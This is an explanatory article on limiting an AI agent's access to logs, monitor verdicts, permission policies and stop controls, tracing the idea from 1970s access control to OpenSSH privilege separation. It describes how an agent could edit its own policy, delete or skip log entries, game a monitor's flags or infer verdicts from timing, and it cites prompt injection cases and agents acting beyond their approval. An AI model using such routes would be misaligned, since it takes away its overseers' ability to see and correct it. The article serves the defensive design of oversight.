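# Restricting which AI components can reach monitoring, logging and control channels

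## Monitoring and control channels, and who may reach them

A monitoring channel gives the overseer of a running program information about the program's behaviour, such as logs, measurements, alerts and the judgements of a second program that watches the first. A control channel lets the overseer stop the program, configure it or give it permissions. Restricting access to these channels means building the system so that each component can read or change only what its own work requires. Most importantly, the monitored component should not be able to edit the record of its actions or change the rules it runs under.

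The idea of restricting access to monitoring and control channels goes back to 1970s computer security. It matters for AI because companies now let language models run commands and edit files, which may let the models reach the files that describe and govern them. In the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries advise organisations to isolate AI agents in enclaves with "no write access to logs" and to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

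### A coding agent and its four interfaces

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any operation the model can request. For example, an agent that repairs faults in a company's software might use tools to read files and run a test suite. The model only produces text, and the ordinary software around it, called the agent runtime, does the rest. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in this loop. The runtime assembles the model's input from standing instructions, stored memory, tool descriptions and the user's request. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the runtime carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the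 model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches a step limit.

The company's system has four components. The agent is the model and any code it writes. The tool runner is the part of the runtime that carries out tool calls. A monitor, perhaps a second language model, reviews what the agent does. An engineer watches and intervenes from an operator console.

These components meet at four interfaces. The action log records every tool call and its result, and the monitor's verdicts mark each call as acceptable or suspicious. The permission policy lists the files, commands and network addresses that the agent's calls may touch, and the stop control is a signal that halts the work. The log and verdicts are monitoring channels, while the policy and stop control are control channels. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed nearly the same channels in a notice of 24 July: live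 monitoring, alerts, logging of actions and outcomes, and mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent.

Suppose the agent asks to run the tests. The tool runner checks the policy, the stop signal and any open verdict, runs the tests, and adds a line to the log. The monitor reads the line and writes a verdict. The engineer sees both the log line and the verdict, and can tighten the policy or stop the work. The tool runner has to repeat its checks before every call. The Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies warn in joint guidance that a system that checks permissions only once, at start-up, keeps applying an outdated "allow" after circumstances have changed.

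### Reading, writing and appending

The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as READ as opposed to WRITE. A component that wrongly holds READ permission can do a different kind of damage from one that wrongly holds WRITE permission.

Unintended writes make a channel worthless. The joint guidance describes a scenario in which an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow the deletion even though the insider has no authority to delete the logs. After unintended writes to a monitoring channel, the overseer later works from a false or empty record. Write access to a control channel does harm sooner, because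 a component that can write the policy can grant itself any permissions the policy withheld, and one that can write to the stop control can clear the stop signal.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers log protection in control AU-9 of its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. The control, as reproduced in STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, requires organisations to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. It counts log settings as audit information, which is sensible because someone who can switch off logging can keep events out of the record without deleting anything.

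Read access is easy to grant carelessly because reading a channel doesn't alter it. A coding agent's log may hold passwords and customer data, so Pirch and colleagues want controls on who can read logs. A component that can see which of its actions the monitor flagged can adjust to the flags, and the monitor may then report fewer problems even though just as many exist. Read access is also hard to undo, because an engineer can restore an altered policy from a copy but can make a component forget what it has read only by discarding everything it has in memory.

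Append access falls between the two, allowing a component to add entries at the end of a record without changing or removing earlier ones. Linux, for example, lets an administrator mark a file as append-only. Append access suits a tool runner, which has new events to report and no reason to revise old ones. But it protects only what is already in the log. A faulty component can still add a false entry or fail to add a true one. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), where "harness" means roughly the runtime and its settings, recommends append-only storage outside the agent's reach but cautions that protected storage cannot establish that the log captured every event, or that a recorded action matches the one the system executed. It proposes recording changes where they take effect and comparing the record with an independent observation of the configuration.

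### Why a component would use access it should not have

Sometimes the cause is a programming or configuration error, which can happen without an attacker. Someone gives an account too broad a role, or an agent inherits a role nobody meant it to have. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system that writes every decision about an agent's actions to a ledger, and found that records could be silently lost when processes wrote to it at the same time. The loss was 9.66% with two writers and 31.32% with eight.

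In other cases somebody misleads the agent through prompt injection, which is text in a document, web page or log that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. The agencies give the example of a phishing email whose text gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Developers cannot simply tell an agent to ignore every instruction it meets. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a tool's documentation also changes what an agent does, and is supposed to. They distinguish a legitimate adjustment from an injection by where the new instruction came from and how far it shifts the task. Current agents have trouble establishing where an instruction came from.

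An agent can also overstep with no error in its permissions and no hostile text in its input, by pursuing its task further than anyone authorised. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small case from Australia in which an AI assistant altered a booking system without approval to reserve gym classes for a user beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The joint guidance gives a hypothetical example closer to control channels, in which an agent told to maximise a server's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. Input filters do not prevent this because, as Jing observes, an action can be dangerous even when every input was trustworthy.

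Each cause has its own fix, whether a corrected setting, better filtering or different training. Denying the agent write access to the policy works against all the causes, because the agent then cannot change the policy, whatever made it try.

Restricting access to these channels works only if something other than the model enforces the restriction. Jing gave three language models a system prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action, then asked them to rule on a set of cases. Together they permitted 349 of the 447 dangerous operations on which they gave a readable decision, or 78.1%. This result comes from one prompt in a single-author preprint, and a better prompt might do better. Christodorescu and colleagues object more generally that even a model that correctly denies access 99% of the time leaves 1% of cases for an attacker to look for.

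### Counting the rights

With four components, four interfaces and two kinds of access (reading and writing), a designer could grant 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 rights. Running all four components under one shared account grants all 32, because the operating system treats them as a single principal (the person, program or agent to which a system grants rights) and cannot give one component fewer rights than another. The agent then holds eight of the 32 rights, which let it read and write the log, the verdicts, the policy and the stop control.

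*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that both systems tested let agents execute arbitrary code with excessive privileges and unrestricted access to the file system. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four enforce file access control at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. They add that most such agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

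Applying two old principles to the coding agent reduces the number of rights to 11. Least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in 1975, gives each principal only the rights it needs for its job. Privilege separation divides a program or system into parts with different rights, so that a fault in one part does not give access to the rights of another. In practice the principles depend on each other, because the monitor and the agent cannot have different rights while both run as the same principal.

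| Component | Action log | Monitor's verdicts | Permission policy | Stop control | Rights held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | none | none | none | none | 0 of 8 |
| Tool runner | append | read | read | read | 4 of 8 |
| Monitor | read | write | none | none | 2 of 8 |
| Operator console | read | read | read, write | write | 5 of 8 |

The table counts appending as a write, though a weaker one. The agent needs no entry because it acts only through requests to the tool runner. The tool runner logs those requests, so the agent influences the log but cannot leave a request out. The tool runner cannot change the policy it enforces, and the monitor can assess log entries but not edit them.

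Even the responsible engineer at the console, who can rewrite the policy and halt the agent, cannot alter the log or a verdict. This is because, as NIST warns in an audit control enhancement reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, people with privileged access who are themselves subject to an audit may inhibit the auditing or modify its records. An engineer who loosened the policy an hour before an accident is in that position. A related enhancement, in myctrl.tools' *AU-9(6) Read-Only Access*, recommends read-only access for some privileged users so that they cannot delete records to cover up malicious activity.

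A count like this is crude because write access to the policy is far more useful to a misbehaving agent than read access, yet both add the same amount to the total of 11. The table is useful because the designer has to justify each entry.

### When the agent's code runs inside the tool runner

Coding agents write programs and then run them. The simplest way to run such a program is inside the tool runner's process, where it shares the tool runner's memory. The operating system then cannot tell the agent's code from the tool runner's, so the agent gains all the tool runner's rights, which are to append to the log and to read the verdicts, the policy and the stop signal. The agent's row in the table goes from zero rights to four, although nobody decided to grant them.

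The problem is worse than the count suggests because the tool runner also performs the checks. Code that shares the tool runner's memory may be able to interfere with a check or keep an action out of the log. The policy would then go unenforced even though the policy file was intact.

The usual way to restrict access is a sandbox, where code can see and use only explicitly allowed resources. *Sandlock* (2026) describes one for agent code on Linux. The code runs under its own policy, which lists the paths it may read, the paths it may write and the network destinations it may contact. The system can hold back the code's file changes, then merge them, discard them or leave them for inspection. It sends selected operating system requests to a function outside the sandbox, which may allow or deny them, or tighten the policy for the rest of the run.

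Where access limits are enforced matters more than which product enforces them. *Permission Denied* (2026), a framework for testing coding agents under such limits, routes network traffic through a proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure, makes the file system read-only outside a small workspace, and runs the agent as a user that cannot regain higher privileges. These limits apply to any process in the environment, including one the agent has just written.

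Components can inherit rights, so a system diagram is poor evidence of which rights each one holds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends inspecting the authority of the running process instead. The auditor lists every destructive action the agent can take without a new human decision, including indirect actions through services that act on its behalf, issue credentials or change policy. For each action, the auditor records which identity enforces the limit, what the action can affect, and the observation that shows whether the system permits or denies it.

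### A twelfth right

The separated design also hinders honest work. Suppose the agent has spent two hours on a repair and a build that used to succeed now fails. A language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so runtimes condense older parts of the conversation, and the agent may no longer have the details of what it changed in the first hour. To debug its work, it must read the action log, which records those details, and this raises the total to 12.

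Letting the agent read the log adds only a modest right, since reading cannot falsify the record. But it exposes whatever else the log contains, such as data from other users' sessions. If the agent earlier copied a hostile web page into the log, reading it back also gives the agent another chance to follow that page's instructions. A designer can offer the agent a filtered extract instead, but somebody has to write and maintain the filter, and the extract will sometimes omit a line the agent needs. Refusing read access altogether keeps the table of access rights simple but makes the agent worse at its job.

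Agents have similar trouble wherever they meet limits they cannot inspect. In *Permission Denied*, the agent learns of each restriction only through a runtime failure, and a forbidden network connection may look much like a broken one. Jing measured how often a wider set of restrictions blocks harmless work. The deployed version of that system, which keeps its policy file and ledger outside the agent's writable area, refused 11.1% of harmless tasks after a case-by-case review. This figure covers the whole arrangement, including the sandbox and the checks on each command, so it doesn't show how many refusals would result from protecting the log alone. Denying a component write access that it never needs may not cause any.

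A harder problem is that the permissions an agent needs change with its task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on one issue in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment. The system can clear the agent's context and set its permissions again, which is secure but loses what the agent had learned, or it can revise the permissions while untrusted text is still in the context. The coding agent's need to read the log also changes with its task. It needs access while it debugs, but a fixed table has to grant that access always or never.

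## The first principles of restricted access, 1972 to 1988

### Control signals on the caller's own line

The American long-distance telephone network was an early large system whose users could reach its control channel. Switching offices signalled one another to report which lines were free, which calls had ended and what number a caller wanted. They sent most of these signals along the same circuit as the conversation, an arrangement called in-band signalling. On long-distance lines the signals were audible tones, and a switching office acted on any tone of the right pitch, whether it came from another office or a caller. *The great blue box phone frauds* (Flory, 1990) describes how callers used this weakness to avoid long-distance charges.

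According to Flory, the permanent fix was to give the signals their own channel. Under the Bell System's new arrangement, common channel interoffice signalling, the computers running two switching offices exchanged signals over a data link entirely separate from the customers' circuits. A caller could still play any tone into the telephone, but the switches no longer took commands from that line.

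Engineers had known for half a century that signals could travel on separate circuits. The Bell System Technical Journal's *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (1978) describes a trial that began in 1922, in which separate telegraph circuits carried the signals for 240 lines between New York and Philadelphia. The equipment spread to few other cities, because few routes were busy enough to justify it and its mechanical parts were expensive to maintain. In the 1950s, Flory reports, the industry rejected separate signalling as too costly and difficult. The tone equipment suited the electromechanical switches of the time, and the Bell companies had invested heavily in it. In the early 1960s, planners recognised that electronic switches would eventually dominate the network and would need a new signalling system.

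In May 1976, the new system linked its first two offices, in Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago. Bell planned to cover about 80% of the lines between long-distance offices by 1985, which meant refitting old switches as well as installing new ones. In the same issue of the journal, Crawford, Funk and colleagues counted 183 offices with the older type of switch at the end of 1976. Bell intended to refit about half of the 164 that already had electronic routing equipment. Even so, the tones stayed in limited use in the United States and Canada until the early 2000s, according to Telephone World's *Telephone Signaling System Technologies*.

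Fraud was only one of the reasons for the change. The Bell System Technical Journal lists other drawbacks of tone signalling: calls over several links took 10 to 20 seconds to connect, the tones could convey few kinds of signal, and every voice circuit needed its own signalling equipment at both ends. Preventing fraud probably wouldn't have saved enough to pay for the new network on its own.

Separation also removed a useful check. When an office sent the dialled number over the voice circuit, the number's arrival showed that the circuit worked. A separate channel can indicate a successful connection even when the line is dead, so the operator needs another way to test the line. Similarly, a protected log may be intact and still not match what the system did.

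### The reference monitor

Telephone customers did not run programs on the switches, so engineers could keep them away from the control channel by moving it. On a shared computer, however, users' programs run on the same machine as the software that is supposed to restrain them. The US Air Force faced this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on what that would require. The panel assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run any program, including one that tried to alter the operating system.

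The panel's proposal starts from a table called an access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or a program, and each column for an object, such as a file or a device. The entry where they meet lists what that subject may do to that object. The coding agent's table of rights in the previous section is a small access matrix. A reference monitor is the mechanism that checks every access against the matrix, and Anderson set three requirements for it:

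- It must be tamper-proof, because the checks are worthless if a program can alter them.
- The system must always invoke it. If the system suspends the checks for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

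Anderson tested a commercial system, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating the operating system itself as the reference monitor would not have met the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

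A tool runner fails the first requirement if it runs the coding agent's programs inside its own process. Moving the agent's code into a sandbox helps only if that code cannot alter the sandbox and the sandbox covers every route to the files it protects.

Anderson doubted that testing could substitute for design. Teams hired to break into systems had succeeded every time that the panel knew of, but Anderson argued that a failed attempt would show only that the particular team had found nothing. He also thought that adding protection to a finished system was unlikely to secure it. The reference monitor depends on the system knowing who is making each request, the hardware working, and other measures protecting the building and the communication lines.

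### Lampson's confinement problem

A reference monitor controls which objects a program can open. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that a program can pass on information without opening anything forbidden. He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program and gives it confidential data. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from transmitting that data to anyone except the customer. Leaks are harder for the customer to notice than malfunctions, which produce wrong answers, because a leak usually leaves no sign.

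Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program can leave data for its owner to collect. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's services, are meant to carry information to the owner. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. One example is the program's effect on how busy the computer is, which other programs can observe.

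The bill is the most instructive of these for oversight because it is a kind of monitoring channel. It reports how the program behaved, and the program can influence the report by behaving differently. Lampson estimated that suitably restricting the bill's form would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. The coding agent can influence an action log in the same way, because it chooses the actions that the tool runner records.

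Information can also leak back to the component under observation. Suppose an agent has no permission to read the monitor's verdicts, but the tool runner pauses for review after every suspicious action. The agent can then learn the verdict from the delay.

The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. Lampson called this "quite impractical", since a program needs the operating system for ordinary work and even ordinary requests can leak. His alternative lets the program call other programs if the customer trusts them or if they run under the same confinement. The customer must also be able to determine everything the program sends through legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, the customer states the price in advance, as on a purchase order, and the seller may refuse the job. For covert channels, the operating system may have to slow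 the program down or generate meaningless disk activity to hide its real behaviour.

Lampson admitted that such enforcement may require substantial resources, and suggested that a customer who can tolerate some leakage might settle for limiting its rate. He also saw no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He argued that confinement is feasible by assuming that his list of examples was complete, so he showed how to block known channels but gave no assurance about unknown ones.

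### Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles

If nobody can list every leak or build a system without flaws, designers need rules that reduce flaws and the harm they cause. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles for this in 1975, and six of them apply directly to monitoring and control channels.

Least privilege, the principle behind the coding agent's table of rights, limits the damage from a mistake and also shortens investigations. If only the operator console can write to the permission policy, someone investigating a change to the policy has one program to examine.

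Separation of privilege, which is different from privilege separation, requires two keys for one action, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to trigger it. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command. A company could apply the principle to its coding agent by requiring two engineers to approve any change that switches off logging.

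Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including accesses during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. For example, a logging service that starts after the programs it records will miss what those programs do before it starts. Saltzer and Schroeder are also skeptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because that result must be updated whenever someone's rights change.

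Under fail-safe defaults, access is refused unless a rule allows it. This makes a designer's mistakes easier to notice, because a program that lacks a right it needs will fail and somebody will complain. If access is allowed by default, a forgotten prohibition causes no visible failure. For example, a rule that forbids the agent to access the current log may leave it free to write to next month's.

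The principle of least common mechanism is to minimise the machinery that many users share and depend on, because every shared part could carry information between users. The principle follows from Lampson's problem, but it is awkward for oversight because a central log and a reference monitor are shared by design. An organisation that gave every component its own log and monitor would struggle to see the whole system. Saltzer and Schroeder ask designers only to minimise shared mechanisms and to take great care with those that remain.

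Psychological acceptability means that the interface should be easy to use and match how people think about their goals, so that they apply the protection routinely and make fewer mistakes. An engineer who has to translate "the agent may read this folder" into an unfamiliar notation will sometimes get it wrong, and one in a hurry may grant far more access than the task needs.

Saltzer and Schroeder described these principles as warnings, so a design that breaks one needs careful review but may still be acceptable. They knew of no complete method for building a large general-purpose system without security flaws. Even the apparently simple scheme of attaching a list of authorised users to each file was "surprisingly intricate" to implement, and they could name only a few complete examples.

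Their greatest practical worry was that rights change. They ask whether a user named O'Hara could ever gain access to file X. Checking the file's access list is not enough to answer this, because O'Hara may be able to change the list, or change who may change it. Withdrawing a right is also difficult. If a file's owner revokes a user's access while that user is working on it, cutting the user off immediately may severely disrupt the work, but waiting for the user to finish may expose data that the owner has just realised is sensitive.

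They also considered whether a reliable record of intrusions could replace stronger prevention. They compared this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but only by leaving damage that the owner will notice. They said computer systems rarely used this approach because a clever attacker could undo the damage and erase the internal record of it. Detection is therefore only as reliable as the protection of the log. Researchers began using cryptography to protect logs in the late 1990s.

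### Clark and Wilson's rules for honest records

The Air Force mainly wanted to keep secrets, but a business often cares more that its accounts are correct. Accountants had centuries of practice in preventing colleagues from falsifying them. In 1987 David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a model for computer systems based on that practice. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a three-day meeting held that October in response to their paper.

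The model marks the data whose correctness matters, such as account balances. Users can change this data only by running approved programs, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. Clark and Wilson called such an operation a well-formed transaction. A transfer program, for example, must subtract from one account exactly what it adds to another. Separate checking programs confirm that the data is valid to begin with, for instance by testing whether the books balance.

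The system then keeps a list of permitted combinations, each naming a user, a program and the data that the user may change with that program. This gives finer control than an access matrix that pairs users with files. For example, a payroll clerk may be allowed to change salary records with the payroll program but not with a text editor.

Separation of duty governs how an organisation fills in this list. Buying something involves approving the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. An employee who can do all four can pay for goods that never arrived, but a false payment requires a conspiracy when different people do them. The rule also covers the control channel, since a person who can approve a program or change its entry in the list may not run that program.

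Clark and Wilson also required every approved program to record enough information in an append-only log for somebody to reconstruct the operation later. The log is itself protected data. The model separates what the computer can enforce from what a person has to certify. A computer can prevent a program from altering old entries, but a person has to examine the program to establish that its new entries are complete and true. Clark and Wilson dealt with this weakness of append access, described in the previous section, by making someone responsible for the examination.

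Certification makes the model laborious to use, because someone has to examine each program before it is approved and again after every change. The result is only as reliable as that person's judgement. Separation of duty also needs enough staff to divide the work, and it fails if they collude.

### The confused deputy

Clark and Wilson's list shows which user is running which program, but not whose rights the program should use when it has some of its own. Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about this problem in his short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

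Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. A user running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging information. The compiler's maintainers later wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files licence", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

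The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user gave BILL as the name of the file for debugging information. The operating system let the compiler open the file for writing because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having rights from two sources. It had the user's rights, because the user had started it, and its own rights over SYSX. It needed its own rights to write the statistics and should have used only the user's to write the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which rights to apply to each. A program that uses its own rights in this way on behalf of a requester who lacks them is called a confused deputy. The compiler's rights were an example of ambient authority, meaning rights that apply to everything a program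 does, whatever the purpose of each request.

The obvious repairs did not work well. The compiler could have refused output files in SYSX, but some users might have had legitimate access to that directory. It could have refused BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the compiler would have needed an update whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two sets of rights to use. This would have stopped the accident, but some applications needed more than two sets, and programs also had rights over things other than files. Meanwhile, the rule for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

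Hardy was most troubled that the debugging code had been correct when its author wrote it. It became wrong when someone else gave the compiler a new right for a different purpose, and finding the fault would have required examining every place where the compiler wrote to a file. The same can happen to a language-model agent when someone adds a credential to its account.

### Why an access list permits the mistake

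An access list records, for each file, which principals may use it and how. Hardy left it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists do not solve the problem. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, give the core of the answer for a similar case: the system checks whether the compiler has permission to write to the billing file, and it does.

It seems that a stricter list would help. Suppose the administrators cancel the home files licence and grant each right separately:

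| Principal | Statistics file | Billing file | User's output file |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | none | none | write |
| Compiler | write | none | uses the user's right |
| Billing program | none | write | none |

The billing file is now safe from the compiler. But the user can still name the statistics file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler must be able to write there to do its job. Whether the compiler is recording statistics or following the user's instruction, the principal, file and operation are the same, so no entry in the list can permit the first and refuse the second. This puts a monitoring channel at risk, since the statistics file records how people use the compiler.

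### How a capability prevents it

Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. An introductory essay in Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. In a typical design, the operating system keeps each program's capabilities in protected memory. The program can refer to a capability on its list, such as the third one, but cannot create a new one.

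On such a system, an administrator would give Hardy's compiler one capability at installation, for writing to the statistics file. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. The compiler uses its own capability to record statistics and the user's to write debugging information. The user has no capability for the billing file or the statistics file, so can't pass one to the compiler. The compiler doesn't have to inspect file names or decide whether the user should have access.

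This works because a capability identifies the file and authorises its use in one step. File names and access lists separate the two, so the user chose the file and the compiler supplied the right to use it. A programmer could still write faulty code that sends debugging output to the statistics file, but a user could no longer cause that by choosing a file name.

### Revoking capabilities and finding who holds them

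Access lists and capabilities are two ways of storing the same access matrix. An access list is a column of the matrix, kept with the file it protects, while a program's set of capabilities is a row, kept with the program. The main objections to capabilities come from this difference.

One objection to capabilities is that they are hard to revoke. With an access list, the owner of a file withdraws access by deleting a name. A capability may have passed from one program to several others, and the owner has no list to edit. The usual reply, which *Capability Myths Demolished* also gives, is for the owner to share a capability for a small forwarding object that passes requests on to the file. When the owner switches off the forwarder, every copy of that capability stops working. This answers the objection in principle, but the owner must set up the forwarder before sharing the file, and each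 request takes an extra step.

Another objection to capabilities is that it is hard to review who holds them. An auditor who wants to know which components can write to the action log can read its access list, but under capabilities the auditor must search every program's holdings. Defenders of capabilities can reply that an access list looks more complete than it is. At Tymshare, the billing file's list would have shown the compiler but not the user who caused the damage through it. O'Hara's case shows a similar gap, because someone missing from a list may be able to change it. Capabilities also make it easy to find everything a program such as the compiler can reach directly, because a reviewer reads one row instead of the list on every file.

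Hardy's colleagues had a more practical fear, that capabilities would fill most of the computer's storage. He reported that their capability-based systems performed excellently and were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many other mechanisms. But he gave no measurements, and he was the senior architect of Key Logic, the company behind a capability-based system called KeyKOS. He also warned that adding capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes produced the disadvantages of both. This was discouraging for anyone with an existing system, who, like the telephone companies, had to choose between living with a known weakness and redesigning the system from the start.

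The reviewer's objection is the more serious one for monitoring and control channels, because an auditor first needs to know who can write to the log. A designer can limit this to a single logging component by giving only that component the write capability and preventing it from passing the capability on. Other components then send their entries to the logging component, which adds them to the log but offers no operation for changing old ones.

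## Splitting programs into privileged and unprivileged parts, 1996 to 2020

In the 1990s, network services on Unix machines often ran as root, the administrator account. The Unix kernel, the core of the operating system, mainly distinguished between root and all other accounts, and it skipped its permission checks for root. A service that needed root for one job, such as reading the password database, could therefore also rewrite the system log, switch off auditing and stop any other program.

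Reading a network packet requires no special rights, but if the packet-reading code ran as root, a small programming error could let an attacker take control of the code and gain root's rights. Careful programming reduced the number of such errors but could not eliminate them, and every outside library added its own.

Programmers split their services into several processes, using protections that Unix already had, because replacing Unix with a capability-based system would have meant starting again. A process is a running program with its own memory, and the kernel prevents processes belonging to other accounts from changing that memory. The Postfix mail system and the vsftpd file server worked this way by 2001. OpenSSH, which lets people log in to remote computers over an encrypted connection, extended this approach.

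### One login to OpenSSH

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they divided the OpenSSH server. The server had kept root privileges throughout every connection because it had to sign messages with the computer's private key and open terminals whenever the user's software requested it. A sandbox around the whole server would have helped little, because it could not detect whether a user had logged in and so would have had to permit everything any logged-in user might do.

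For each connection, the divided server starts a privileged process that runs as root and an unprivileged child that handles all the network traffic. The child runs under an account with no privileges of its own and can access only an empty, read-only directory instead of the full file system. When it needs an operation that requires root privileges, it sends a request to the privileged process, which accepts only a fixed list of request types.

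The child first agrees on encryption keys with the user's software. It needs suitable numbers from a file that it cannot open, so it requests them from the privileged process. It then requests a signature to prove the server's identity. The private key stays in the privileged process, which returns only the signature. At this stage the privileged process accepts only these two requests, each once.

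When the keys are in place, the only valid request is to check the user's name. The privileged process looks up the name, stores it and reports whether it is valid. After that, it accepts requests to check a password or another proof of identity. The child passes on what the user typed and receives the result, but the privileged process decides whether the login succeeded, so an attacker who controls the child cannot just declare the user logged in. If the child sends a request that is not allowed at that point, the privileged process shuts down.

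After a successful login, the child needs the user's rights, but Unix has no portable way for a process without root's rights to switch accounts. The child therefore packs up its working data, hands it to the privileged process and exits. The privileged process then starts a new child, which switches to the user's account and unpacks the data. Corrupted data from the first child cannot harm the privileged process, which never unpacks it.

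Provos and colleagues call this hand-over "messy". Compression was the hardest part, because each compressed message depends on everything sent before it, so the new child needed the compression data from the old one. They put this data in memory that the child shares with the privileged process. They also considered keeping the first child alive to handle encryption and starting a second one for the user's commands. This would have avoided the hand-over, but every login would have needed a third process and more copying of data. The security gain would have been small except on servers that restrict users to certain commands, because elsewhere a logged-in user can already run any command under that account.

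The new child still sends a few requests to the privileged process. For example, the privileged process opens a terminal for the user and passes the open file to the child. An open file passed this way is ordinary Unix's closest equivalent to the capabilities described in the previous section.

### What the split cost and what it contained

Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines of code and added about 3,000 more. They then counted the lines that run with and without special rights, including the libraries that OpenSSH uses:

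| Part of the program | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged | 17,589 | 67.7% |
| Privileged | 8,391 | 32.3% |

They estimated from this that two-thirds of future programming errors would no longer give an attacker extra rights. The estimate assumes that errors are spread fairly evenly through the code, which is doubtful. Code that interprets a stranger's network packets probably attracts more attacks than other code of the same length, and most of it is in the child, so the estimate is probably too low.

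Splitting the program did not measurably slow it in tests on a 1.13 GHz laptop. Without compression, a login took 0.767 seconds before the split and 0.774 seconds after it, and sending ten megabytes took 1.989 seconds before and 1.994 seconds after. The differences with compression were just as slight, and all four differences were smaller than the measurement error. This is not surprising, because the two processes exchange only short messages. A program that moved large amounts of data between its parts might slow down more.

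Provos and colleagues also examined five known flaws that could each give an attacker root privileges on the undivided server. Three required no login: an arithmetic error in packet-processing code, a memory error in the zlib compression library, and a fault in the code for challenge-response logins. The other two let a logged-in user become root. In the divided server, all five would have given the attacker only the privileges of the child process.

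The zlib case is the best argument for the design, because nobody could have found that flaw by reading OpenSSH's own code. Some of the flaws were also unknown when the team implemented the split, so the design was not tailored to them. However, the sample is small and includes only flaws in code that the team had moved to the unprivileged child process. An error in the third of the code that stayed privileged could still give an attacker full control of the system.

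Even when a flaw is contained, an attacker who controls the first child can still open network connections from inside the organisation or use up the machine's memory and processor time. Provos and colleagues suggest addressing these problems by limiting the child's resources and using an outside sandbox. The OpenSSH maintainers later made privilege separation mandatory, evidently because they judged that its benefits outweighed the remaining weaknesses.

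### Separate rights over Linux's monitoring channels

OpenSSH's privileged process still held all of root's rights, although it used only a few. Linux, a Unix-like system, had begun to divide those rights in version 2.2 of its kernel, which gave each one a separate flag that an administrator can grant to a program or withhold.

These Linux flags are called capabilities, but each one permits a kind of operation wherever it applies, not just on one named object. For example, a program with the flag that overrides file permissions can override them on every file. Each flag is therefore a smaller piece of ambient authority, and a program that holds one can still become a confused deputy.

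Several flags govern monitoring channels. Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists what each permits:

| Flag | What it permits |
|---|---|
| CAP_AUDIT_WRITE | adding records to the kernel's audit log |
| CAP_AUDIT_READ | reading the audit log |
| CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL | switching auditing on or off and changing its filter rules |
| CAP_SYSLOG | privileged operations on the kernel's own messages |
| CAP_PERFMON | measuring the performance of other programs and of the kernel |
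| CAP_BPF | loading small programs into the kernel |

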